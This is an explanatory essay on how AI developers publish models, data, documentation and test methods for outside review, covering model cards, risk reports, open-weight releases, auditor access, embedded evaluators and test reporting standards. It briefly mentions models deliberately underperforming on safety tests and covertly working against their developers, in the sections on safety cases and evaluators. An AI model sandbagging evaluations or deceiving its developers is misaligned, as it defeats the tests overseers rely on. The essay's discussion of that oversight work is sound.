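# Publishing AI models, documentation and test methods so that outside experts can review them

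## What AI developers publish and who reviews it

AI developers are the companies, universities and non-profit groups that train AI models. Each decides how much to publish of its model, the data and code that produced it, the rules it set for the model, and the tests it ran before release. Those decisions determine what outsiders can check. If a developer publishes everything, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training and the tests. If it offers only a chatbot and a list of scores, the public has to take most of its claims on trust. The largest companies publish something in between, and some also show a few outside reviewers material that they keep from everyone else.

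### What a developer can publish

A model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are often billions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The other things a developer can publish either were used to produce the weights or describe how the finished model should behave and how it performed.

| Item | What it contains | What a reader can check |
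|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained parameters | How the model responds to any input, and what happens inside it |
| Training data | The text, images and human ratings the model learned from | Whether they include private or copyrighted material, or questions from a later test |
| Training code | The programs and settings that filter the data and run the training | Whether the method matches the developer's description of it |
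| Behaviour specification | How the developer wants the model to act | Whether a bad answer breaks the developer's rules or follows from them |
| Safety framework | Which dangers the developer tests for, and what it does when a model crosses a threshold | Whether the developer's known actions match its promises |
| Test methods | Tasks, code, prompts, scoring rules and settings | Whether the test is sound, and whether a rerun gives the same score |
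| Results | Scores and findings | How the model compares with others, if the testing was sound |

Some of these materials are of little use alone. A reader who has the test methods but cannot query the model can criticise a test but not repeat it. Without the training data, a reader of the results cannot rule out contamination, where test questions or answers leak into training and inflate the score.

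Outsiders can also check compliance with a behaviour specification more easily than with a safety framework. Any user of a chatbot can compare its answers with the specification, but a safety framework mostly concerns events inside the company. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a safety framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as voluntary. The policy has chapters on risk reports, redactions and external review. Its readers can see what the company has promised, but they need internal evidence to know whether it kept those promises.

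### From datasheets to risk reports

The documents that developers publish today derive from two proposals made in 2018. In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for the datasets used to train and test AI models. They had in mind three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women up to 33% of the time. To fill in a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what others should use it for, and who will distribute and maintain it. The researchers worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no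 answers and opposed automating the process because they wanted makers to think about the dataset as they wrote. A datasheet is the maker's own account, and the researchers did not offer it as proof of what a dataset contains.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues extended the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. A model card is one to two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They mainly ask developers to break down results by group, and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. Their example is a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination because the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for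 factory work, but the women it hired were white and the Black workers were men, so neither group included Black women.

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. They expected companies to adopt model cards partly out of self-interest, because users would favour models they could compare. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, provides some support for this. It found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

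A two-page card is enough for a program that detects smiles, but general-purpose chatbots can do thousands of things and reach the public inside products with their own filters and tools. Chatbot developers therefore issue system cards, longer reports that accompany a release and cover the tests and safeguards of the whole product. These reports can still be vague about training data. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described the data as a mix of public information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a scheme that scores developers on disclosure, gave the company zero for explaining how it acquired its data.

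Risk reports are the newest type of publication. Anthropic issued the first under its current policy in February 2026, to assess how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose, given their abilities and the company's precautions. These reports are not tied to a single product launch. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 edition describes the relevant models, their behaviour and the safeguards for each type of risk, and gives an overall level of risk as of July 15.

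Risk reports resemble a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An outsider can fault a model card or a risk report for leaving something out, but can also accept every fact in a risk report and still reject its conclusion. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came close to doing this with Anthropic's February report, which argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. After reading that section and non-public material, METR (2026) judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR later issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

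### Open-weight and fully open models

Developers often call any downloadable model "open source". *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) argues that most such releases contain little beyond the model's architecture and final weights, frequently under licences that restrict what users may do. The accurate name for these is open-weight models. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code, intermediate versions and test methods.

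To show how much lies between the two, White and colleagues sort 17 components of a release into three classes:

- **Class III, Open Model**, covers the architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and cards for the model and its data. Users can study, alter and build on the model, but they cannot confirm everything its producer claims.
- **Class II, Open Tooling**, adds the code for training and running the model, and the code and data for evaluating it. An outsider can now test the producer's assertions and look for bugs.
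- **Class I, Open Science**, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An outsider can follow the model through its whole development.

Under this scheme, a required component does not count as open if its producer's licence places any restrictions on it, even if people can download it freely.

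Under the Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not always the data itself. The organisation explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that it wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law may allow a developer to train on records but not to share them. Volunteers who tried out the definition found that Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute AI2, met it, while Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok did not because they lacked required components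 or had incompatible legal terms.

A model can therefore qualify as open source without meeting the requirements for Class I. The difference may matter little to someone who wants to build a similar system. A hospital, for example, could follow the description of the training data and assemble a matching dataset from its own patients. The difference matters more to a reviewer, who needs the data itself to search for leaked test questions.

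### Four kinds of access

A company that keeps its model's weights private can still let selected reviewers examine them. What reviewers can find out, such as whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon, depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) divides this access into four kinds.

With black-box access, the reviewer can send the model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to test whether the model still refuses when the same request is worded a hundred different ways. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, so the reviewer can estimate how close it came to complying when it refused. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights and internal activity, and allows fine-tuning, a round of further training. The reviewer can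 then test whether the model still contains the dangerous knowledge it refuses to share, and whether a little retraining would make it share that knowledge.

Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, code, logs, internal documents and conversations with staff. Reviewers can use it to learn about the developer, including whether employees had already found a given problem and what they did about it. Casper and colleagues point out that a model card is a limited form of this access. Full records of training and testing provide much more information. White-box access cannot replace outside-the-box access, because a model's weights do not record the decisions behind them.

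Terms for levels of access are used in different ways, which can make two audits look more alike than they are. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access, but typically not the training data. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under review. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats depth of access, information and time as separate dimensions, and notes that two outside teams had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

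### Who the reviewers are

An outside reviewer is anyone not employed by the developer who examines its models, documents or practices. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) describe two jobs for these reviewers in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*. One is to verify what developers say, since a company may know more than it admits. Tobacco firms, for example, concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. The other is to find what the developer missed, since even a developer acting in good faith can overlook some of a language model's many possible behaviours.

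Independent researchers test AI models without an invitation from the developer. They use the public product, or the model's weights if available, and can send the developer a flaw report, a documented account of a fault for those who can fix it. They can publish without anyone's approval, but they usually see only what the public sees.

Contracted evaluators get more access but must accept conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements: outside groups run their own tests on early versions of a model, review the company's methods, or have specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. For GPT-5, some testers received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's written reasoning. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company offers to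 pay all evaluators, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the findings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal kind of review, the audit, which combines verification and evaluation. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as the amount of computing used in training, while evaluation measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. Auditors also judge the company against relevant standards and use non-public information. The paper proposes levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. METR's review of the Anthropic report had some of these features, but it covered one section and assessed the company's own argument.

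Government institutes also test models before release. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers addressed before launch.

The newest kind of outside reviewer is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access like that of its own staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the version about to be released, while some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model internally. In November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their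 developers, is sending six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception.

These people are probably not embedded evaluators in the full sense. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but agreed that the access fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

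### Four positions and five questions

Supporters of full openness want developers to publish weights, training data and code so that anyone can test and reproduce the work without asking permission. Others want developers to publish the documents and test methods but withhold the model. They argue that the public can judge a developer's rules and tests without having the model, which nobody can recall after release. Supporters of confidential access, including Brundage and colleagues, think that many important details should stay secret and that independent experts should inspect them and publish their conclusions. Sceptics doubt that any of these approaches restrains a developer, and can point to Enron, whose outside auditors failed to uncover and report its fraud.

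The disagreement turns on five questions:

1. Do outsiders find faults in published material, and do developers then fix them?
2. How much access does a reviewer need?
3. What does publication give to attackers, to rival companies and to the models under test?
4. Can reviewers stay independent and free to publish when the developer admits them and often pays them?
5. Will developers go on disclosing if no law requires it?

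## The case for publishing models, training data and code

Supporters of full openness object to taking developers' claims on trust. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that develops the Olmo models, wants developers to publish the evidence for their claims. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers need a model's data, code, checkpoints, evaluations and training process to reproduce results and judge claims about safety.

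Ai2 thinks publishing weights alone is not enough, because they reveal little about how a model came to behave as it does. When OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, Ai2's senior director of AI, Hanna Hajishirzi, welcomed them but argued that AI progresses best when developers open their data too, GeekWire reported.

### The argument

Anyone can review a fully open model without the developer's permission. They can download Ai2's Olmo and its training data, for example, look for whatever worries them, and publish the result even if Ai2 objects.

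Publishing a model lets other people repeat a reviewer's tests. If a reviewer reports a fault after confidential access to a private model, readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the company. With a published model, a second group can run the same test on the same weights, even years later, because the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

Publication also helps reviewers find the causes of a model's errors. A chatbot's wrong answer about a drug could come from errors in the training text, from a shortage of text about that drug, or from a later stage of training. To identify the cause, a reviewer needs the training data and checkpoints as well as the weights.

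Few universities or small companies can build a capable model from scratch, so they rely on what others publish. Ai2 warns that without open models, data and code, fewer groups could contribute and a small number of companies would set much of the field's technical direction. A hospital or government that has its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the developer does next, but criminals with a copy can also keep using it. Ai2 also argues that American researchers increasingly rely on open models from abroad, and it wants them to have domestic ones.

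### What researchers did with Olmo

Ai2 gives three examples of research on Olmo and claims that a fully open model was "essential" to each. It does not name the papers, but its descriptions match four studies, since the first example appears to cover two. The claim fits some of these studies much better than others.

The case for publishing training data is strongest for the study of contamination, the presence of test questions in that data. Developers routinely remove exact copies of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that were the same in substance but worded differently. They searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% random sample of its pretraining data, the text that a model learns from first. A program ranked passages by their similarity to each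 test question, and a language model judged whether the closest ones posed the same problem. Every question in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one such duplicate, as did about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It did not improve on a related test, which suggests that it had learned to answer MuSR questions rather than to reason better. This is weak evidence, because its scores on the related test were so close to chance. In a more realistic experiment, the team mixed in duplicates at the rate it had estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000 examples for each question. Three models trained this way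 scored about 10 to 11 percentage points higher on unseen MuSR questions than the same models trained on clean data. Outsiders could have run the training experiments on other models, but they could not have searched for duplicates in data that a developer kept private.

Training data was also important to *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models' knowledge runs up to the date their developers give. If it doesn't, someone who asks a chatbot about tax law may get last year's rules. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. They took the month whose versions a model predicted best as its effective cutoff. The RedPajama model had been trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet it best predicted versions from around 2019.

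This test can be run without training data on any model whose word probabilities are available. To explain the result, however, the researchers had to search published training sets. They found that recent copies of the web contained many old versions of pages, and that the filters meant to remove duplicates missed near-identical ones. Olmo was only one of eight models or model families in the study.

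Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, asked whether models know about drugs or guess from their names. Many drug names have standard endings: "-cillin", for example, marks a type of antibiotic. The researchers invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and found that the ending alone often led models to treat them as real. They then took 653 real drugs and made three altered versions of each name, one with an invented beginning, one with an invented ending, and one with both. For each version, they recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct definition, and calculated an affix score:

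*affix score = (p for real ending only − p for wholly invented name) ÷ (p for real name − p for wholly invented name)*

A score near 1 means the name's ending accounts for almost all of the model's apparent knowledge of the drug. In this multiple-choice test, Olmo relied mainly on the ending for 120 drugs and on the full name for 115. For another 384, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one.

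Most of this work needed only the model's probabilities, and the researchers also applied it to Qwen, an open-weight model. Olmo's training data also let them count how often each drug appeared. Olmo tended to rely more on endings for rarer drugs, though the correlation was weak, at −0.21. Its checkpoints showed that it learned the meaning of endings early in training and facts about particular drugs later.

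The fourth study, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), used Olmo rather than GPT-4 because the researchers had to see inside the model. Any open-weight model would have allowed this, so they did not need a fully open one. When they prompted Olmo to describe imaginary patients with various diseases, it made 98% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, women, compared with about 64% of real American patients. The researchers then copied Olmo's internal activity for the word "Male" into the model as it wrote about a patient, and when they amplified this signal, every patient became a man. They used a similar method to assign a race to patients in real hospital records. Olmo classified Black patients as at risk of depression about 8 percentage points more often than white patients, though the gap varied with the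 wording of the question.

### How Marin develops models in public

A developer that publishes everything on release day may still have made every decision in private. Marin, which calls itself an open lab, instead shares its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works.

Under Marin's guidelines, an experiment begins as an "issue", a public discussion page on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The proposer describes the change, how to measure its effect, and what they expect or hope to find. Marin treats this as a preregistration, which makes it hard for anyone to claim afterwards that they had expected a surprising result. The proposer then submits the code with a very small trial run and a cost estimate. Other people review these before the full experiment starts, and the results go on the same page. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists failures along with successes.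 For instance, reformatted Wikipedia pages brought no major improvement.

Marin's Issue 1295 was a proposal to train a model with 32 billion parameters, using a recipe that had worked for one with 8 billion. According to Marin's account, about 70,000 training steps went roughly as expected, except that the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, kept jumping. Some outsiders following the run told the team that it was doomed, while others thought the jumps looked acceptable.

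The team limited how far each step could change the model. It also began to skip unusually large updates, as Olmo's training code does, on a tip from Olmo researcher Luca Soldaini. The jumps continued, and by step 80,000 the team could no longer control them. It opened new issues for two rescue attempts, one of which replaced the algorithm that adjusts the weights, but both failed. Finally, the team carried over the existing weights and added QK-Norm to the architecture, a component that keeps certain internal values from growing too large, and the jumps disappeared.

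Another problem emerged in the last stage of training. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The team found that GSM8K's test questions had entered the training data through an old copy of an Ai2 dataset. Contamination usually raises scores, but these questions were formatted differently from those in Marin's test, and the team thinks the mismatch lowered the score. The team went back to step 160,000, replaced the mathematics data, improved its shuffling of the training text, and ran the last stage again. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

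*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2's researchers also found GSM8K questions throughout their data and that, as at Marin, these did not improve the score. They could make this comparison because Marin had published an embarrassing mistake in detail.

### Proposing changes and building rival versions

Some supporters hope that openness will let the public share in governing AI. In a project like Marin, an outsider can propose a change by opening an issue and can contest a decision on the page where the team discussed it. The maintainers still decide, and they are not obliged to accept even a good idea. According to Marin's guide for contributors, they are unlikely to accept stylistic rewrites or speculative changes, and they refuse unsolicited code that an AI agent produced in one attempt.

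Someone who loses an argument with a project's maintainers can build a rival version from the same code, which programmers call forking. Ali Farhadi, then Ai2's chief executive, told the Associated Press in 2025 that the core of open-source software was being able to understand, change and fork what others had made. This puts some pressure on maintainers, because a rival version can win over their users.

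Marin itself drew heavily on other developers' work. It copied the dimensions of its 32-billion-parameter model from Ai2's OLMo 2 and took most of its training text from a collection published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The finished model averaged 65.2 across 19 tests, against 63.2 for OLMo 2. A team that has only a model's weights can modify it but cannot change the data it was originally trained on.

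These powers concern how people build a model. They do not give parents a say in whether a school uses a chatbot, or workers a say in whether their employer does. People who cannot understand the code will struggle to use these powers at all.

### Opening companies' internal models

The largest AI companies keep their best models' weights private and use some models internally that the public never sees. Under a 2026 proposal called internal model transparency, once a company started using a model internally, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at other AI companies, and perhaps to trusted evaluators such as METR.

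The proposal is meant to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. A model that is good at this research helps its owner build better models of every kind, so each company fears that a rival will get one first. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best scientific data. If Anthropic can keep its model private, it can use the model to overtake DeepMind in science. If Anthropic has to share the model, DeepMind can combine it with better data and stay ahead. Anthropic would then have paid for a tool that helped its rival at least as much as itself. Each company would prefer to let someone else build such tools, so progress would slow, and no regulator would have to decide which models were too dangerous.

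Sharing would also make it harder for one company to pull far ahead of the rest, and it would let rival safety teams look for faults the developer missed. They could do this without the weights. The proposal requires only that they can use the model, so it offers much less than an Olmo release.

The argument about incentives is plausible but untested, and its proponent sees problems with it. In the short term, sharing would probably speed up AI progress overall because it would help the companies that are behind. A company could offer rivals a weakened version of its model or charge absurd prices for the full version, and the US government lacks much of the technical capacity to check for this. Companies would also keep building strong coding models because customers pay for them.

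*AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would go further and have developers publicly disclose every advance in their algorithms immediately. This would require an international agreement and much more monitoring. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a company is offering a model to its rivals, but it is far harder to check whether its researchers are keeping an idea to themselves.

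### People, computing power and a duty to respond

Even when a model is published, outside researchers may lack the money or computing power to examine it fully. Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data because they could not afford more. Mo and colleagues studied the internal activity of only two small models because they lacked computing power. Repeating a whole training run costs far more. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, occupied a large reserved block of Google's TPU chips for most of its training. Open review may therefore be practical mainly for a few wealthy organisations.

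Advocates can reply that reviewers seldom need to repeat a whole run. They can search the data, study the checkpoints or experiment on small models, which sometimes reveal much about large ones. In 2026 Marin used small models to forecast the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, and registered the forecast in advance. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page for one model in the series, the forecast was within 0.2% of the result and took 300 times less computing than the large run.

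Small teams can also do more than their size suggests. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that one person kept the training run going on most days. Advocates look to outside funding for computing power. *Open by design* (Ai2, 2026) announced the first working systems of a shared infrastructure project, for which the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA had awarded Ai2 $152 million. These replies are stronger on staff than on computing power, because a project that depends on Google's chips or NVIDIA's money is still subject to the concentration of power that openness is supposed to reduce.

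Publication does not oblige a developer to answer its critics either. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's training data. The Olmo team fixed the error, but it could have ignored the finding. Advocates would point out that other people could then remove the copied questions and train a corrected model themselves. That is realistic for a small model, but the shortage of computing power makes it difficult for a large one.

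Developers may also conclude that openness hurts their reputation. Spiesberger and colleagues found the contamination because Ai2 had published Olmo's training data, and they warned that it would be unfair to assume Olmo was unusually contaminated. They think the leading companies' larger, private datasets probably contain more duplicates, but they cannot check.

Fully open models are also unlikely to include the most capable ones. Nathan Lambert, a research scientist at Ai2, told Turing Post that he expected open models to drive the next ten years of AI research but did not believe they would ever catch up with closed ones. If he is right, outsiders will be able to examine the most capable models only as far as their owners allow.

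## The case for publishing documents and test methods but not the model

Outsiders may not need a copy of a model to find mistakes in its developer's reasoning. Suppose a company argues that its chatbot could not help anyone make a biological weapon because it did badly on a chemistry test. A biologist who reads the test may notice that it has no questions about growing viruses. She needs only the questions and the company's argument to make that criticism.

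People who take this view want developers to publish their rules, tests and arguments about risk, but keep the weights secure. They accept that outsiders will be unable to repeat some of the tests, because they think keeping dangerous models away from criminals matters more.

### Capabilities, goals and safety cases

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. But they agreed on four transparency measures, which they described in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Governments could require these measures, or companies could adopt them voluntarily.

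Under the first measure, a developer would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in one of its models. It would not have to explain how it achieved this, and it could report through a government institute that kept the developer's name secret. Ball and Kokotajlo argued that the public cannot deliberate about AI policy without knowing what companies are building. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should.

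Developers would also publish their training goals in a behaviour specification. Users could then tell whether a strange answer was intended, and researchers could collect and study the unintended ones. Readers might also spot problems in the specification itself, much as programmers find security holes in open-source code. The two men gave most weight to the democratic argument that if AI systems are going to work throughout the economy and government, people deserve to know what principles companies are training them to follow.

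The third measure was to publish safety cases, with redactions to protect trade secrets. Scientists and the public would read them and send criticism, but no regulator would have to approve them. The last measure was legal protection for whistleblowers, who can reveal what a company has left out of its documents.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that a safety case should also list its assumptions. Developers often argue that a model is safe because it failed certain tests. They list the ways it could cause harm, design simpler tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do the simpler tasks. If it can't, they conclude that it can't do the harmful ones either. This reasoning works only if the list of harms is complete, if no model could do the harmful task without being able to do the simpler one, and if the testers got the best performance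 the model was capable of.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is human misuse, since experts can anticipate much of what a criminal would try. They are more pessimistic about models that act on their own, because such a model might find a method no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the test. They want regulators to halt development when a company cannot justify its assumptions. Someone who thinks this goes too far could still want companies to publish the list.

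Readers have already found weaknesses this way. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analysis of the biological tests that OpenAI published for its o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell from the results whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

### More people to check the work

Kokotajlo later made a broader argument against secrecy in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the first company that builds AGI to hide it for months because it fears a public backlash and rivals. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives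 and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

Kokotajlo thinks such a group would probably miss something important. He estimates that if the company published its safety case and let outside scientists study the model, 10 to 1,000 times as much "brainpower" would go into searching for errors. This is a guess, and many of the extra readers would lack the expertise to help. Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a more representative range of critics.

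Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race between companies. He changed his mind when he concluded that they were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects the Chinese government to learn the main facts through spying, whether or not the American public knows them. He cites the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is wrong and rivals do learn something useful from publication, the case for it is weaker.

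He also wants companies to let at least 10,000 outside researchers query every model in internal use, under heavy monitoring, and to let employees criticise the safety case in public without approval. Companies would still keep the weights private so that terrorists could not get them.

### What a test report has to contain

A company can publish hundreds of pages without giving readers what they need to check its conclusions. Researchers have therefore drawn up standards for reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote one for tests of chemical and biological abilities after consulting 23 experts from companies, governments and elsewhere. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover:

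- the threat that the test is meant to measure
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they tried to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation
- the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- a comparison, usually with human experts
- how the developer interpreted the results

Many of the criteria take only a sentence or two to meet. For example, the developer states how many questions the test had, which version of the model it tested and whether the model's safeguards were on. Other criteria require the developer to make a decision before the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, a company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science graduate with no special training, will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. This prevents the company from moving the threshold after it sees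 the score.

STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests. A company could get full marks for a useless test if it disclosed enough for readers to see that the test was useless.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. There were seven criteria that none of them met, even partially. For instance, none included a sample question or specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

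These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but few readers would have guessed that the format could hide the improvement.

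STREAM mostly concerns the test itself. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted reports to also describe the circumstances, such as who did the testing and who paid for it. They proposed six types of information and looked for them in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside groups.

| Type of information | What a report should disclose | What the 20 reports disclosed |
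|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | The evaluators' expertise and background | 12 covered expertise, 3 covered background |
| Scope | What they tested and why, and when the result will go out of date | All covered the scope at least briefly, but none gave an expiry condition |
| Methodology | How they ran the test, and how its scores relate to the real danger | All gave at least an outline |
| Access and resources | What they could see of the model, and their time and computing power | 7 covered this |
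| Integrity | How the developer chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 3 covered this |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can send corrections | 4 covered checks before publication, 5 offered a way to send corrections |

The result for integrity is even worse than it looks, because the three reports mostly gave contract details for people who took the test to provide a human comparison, and gave little information about the evaluators. Staufer and colleagues scored the reports on a simple three-point scale, so small differences in score mean little, but the gaps in the table are too large for that to matter much. A reader who doesn't know whether the testers had two days or two months can't tell whether a reassuring result means the model is safe or the test was rushed.

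Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company withhold these if it showed them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and published that body's statement about them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would withhold more. Its *Issue Brief* on biological tests puts key findings and study limitations in a public tier but reserves in-depth evaluation methods for trusted networks. Outsiders need many of those methods to judge whether a test was any good. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that a network of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, agrees that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but has yet to agree on what evaluators should keep back.

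### How the number of tasks changes a result

Readers need even the most tedious of these details. For example, suppose a company reports in its system card that a model solved 30% of the tasks in a hacking test. The company's safety framework sets the danger threshold at 40%, so the company concludes that the model is below the threshold.

If the test had 40 tasks, the model solved 12 of them. A slightly different set of 40 tasks might have given 10 or 15. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

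*interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the observed success rate (0.30), *n* is the number of tasks (40), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 18% to 45%. The true rate could easily be above the company's threshold, so the test does not establish that the model is below it. A model that solved exactly 40% of such tasks in the long run would solve 12 or fewer of the 40 about one time in eight.

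With 400 tasks and the same score, the interval would run from about 26% to 35%, and the company's claim would be much stronger. About 100 tasks would bring the upper end just below 40%. Readers cannot work this out from "30%" alone. Small tests are common enough to worry about. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons.

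The calculation assumes that the 40 tasks are like a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that evaluators often confuse different notions of performance. A Future Ethics summary of the agency's work distinguishes accuracy on the test's own questions from accuracy on similar questions. If the company ran the same 40 tasks a thousand times, it would learn the model's success rate on those tasks very precisely but little more about other tasks.

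The interval also leaves out errors in the testing itself. If the testers gave the model poor instructions or too little time, its true ability could be well above 45%, so readers need to know the elicitation methods as well as the number of tasks.

### Sharing the test software

A written description of a test usually leaves out choices that affect the score. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* lists many of them, including the wording of the instructions, the limit on answer length, and whether the model may retry after a failure. If the developer publishes the test software, other people can see these choices and change them.

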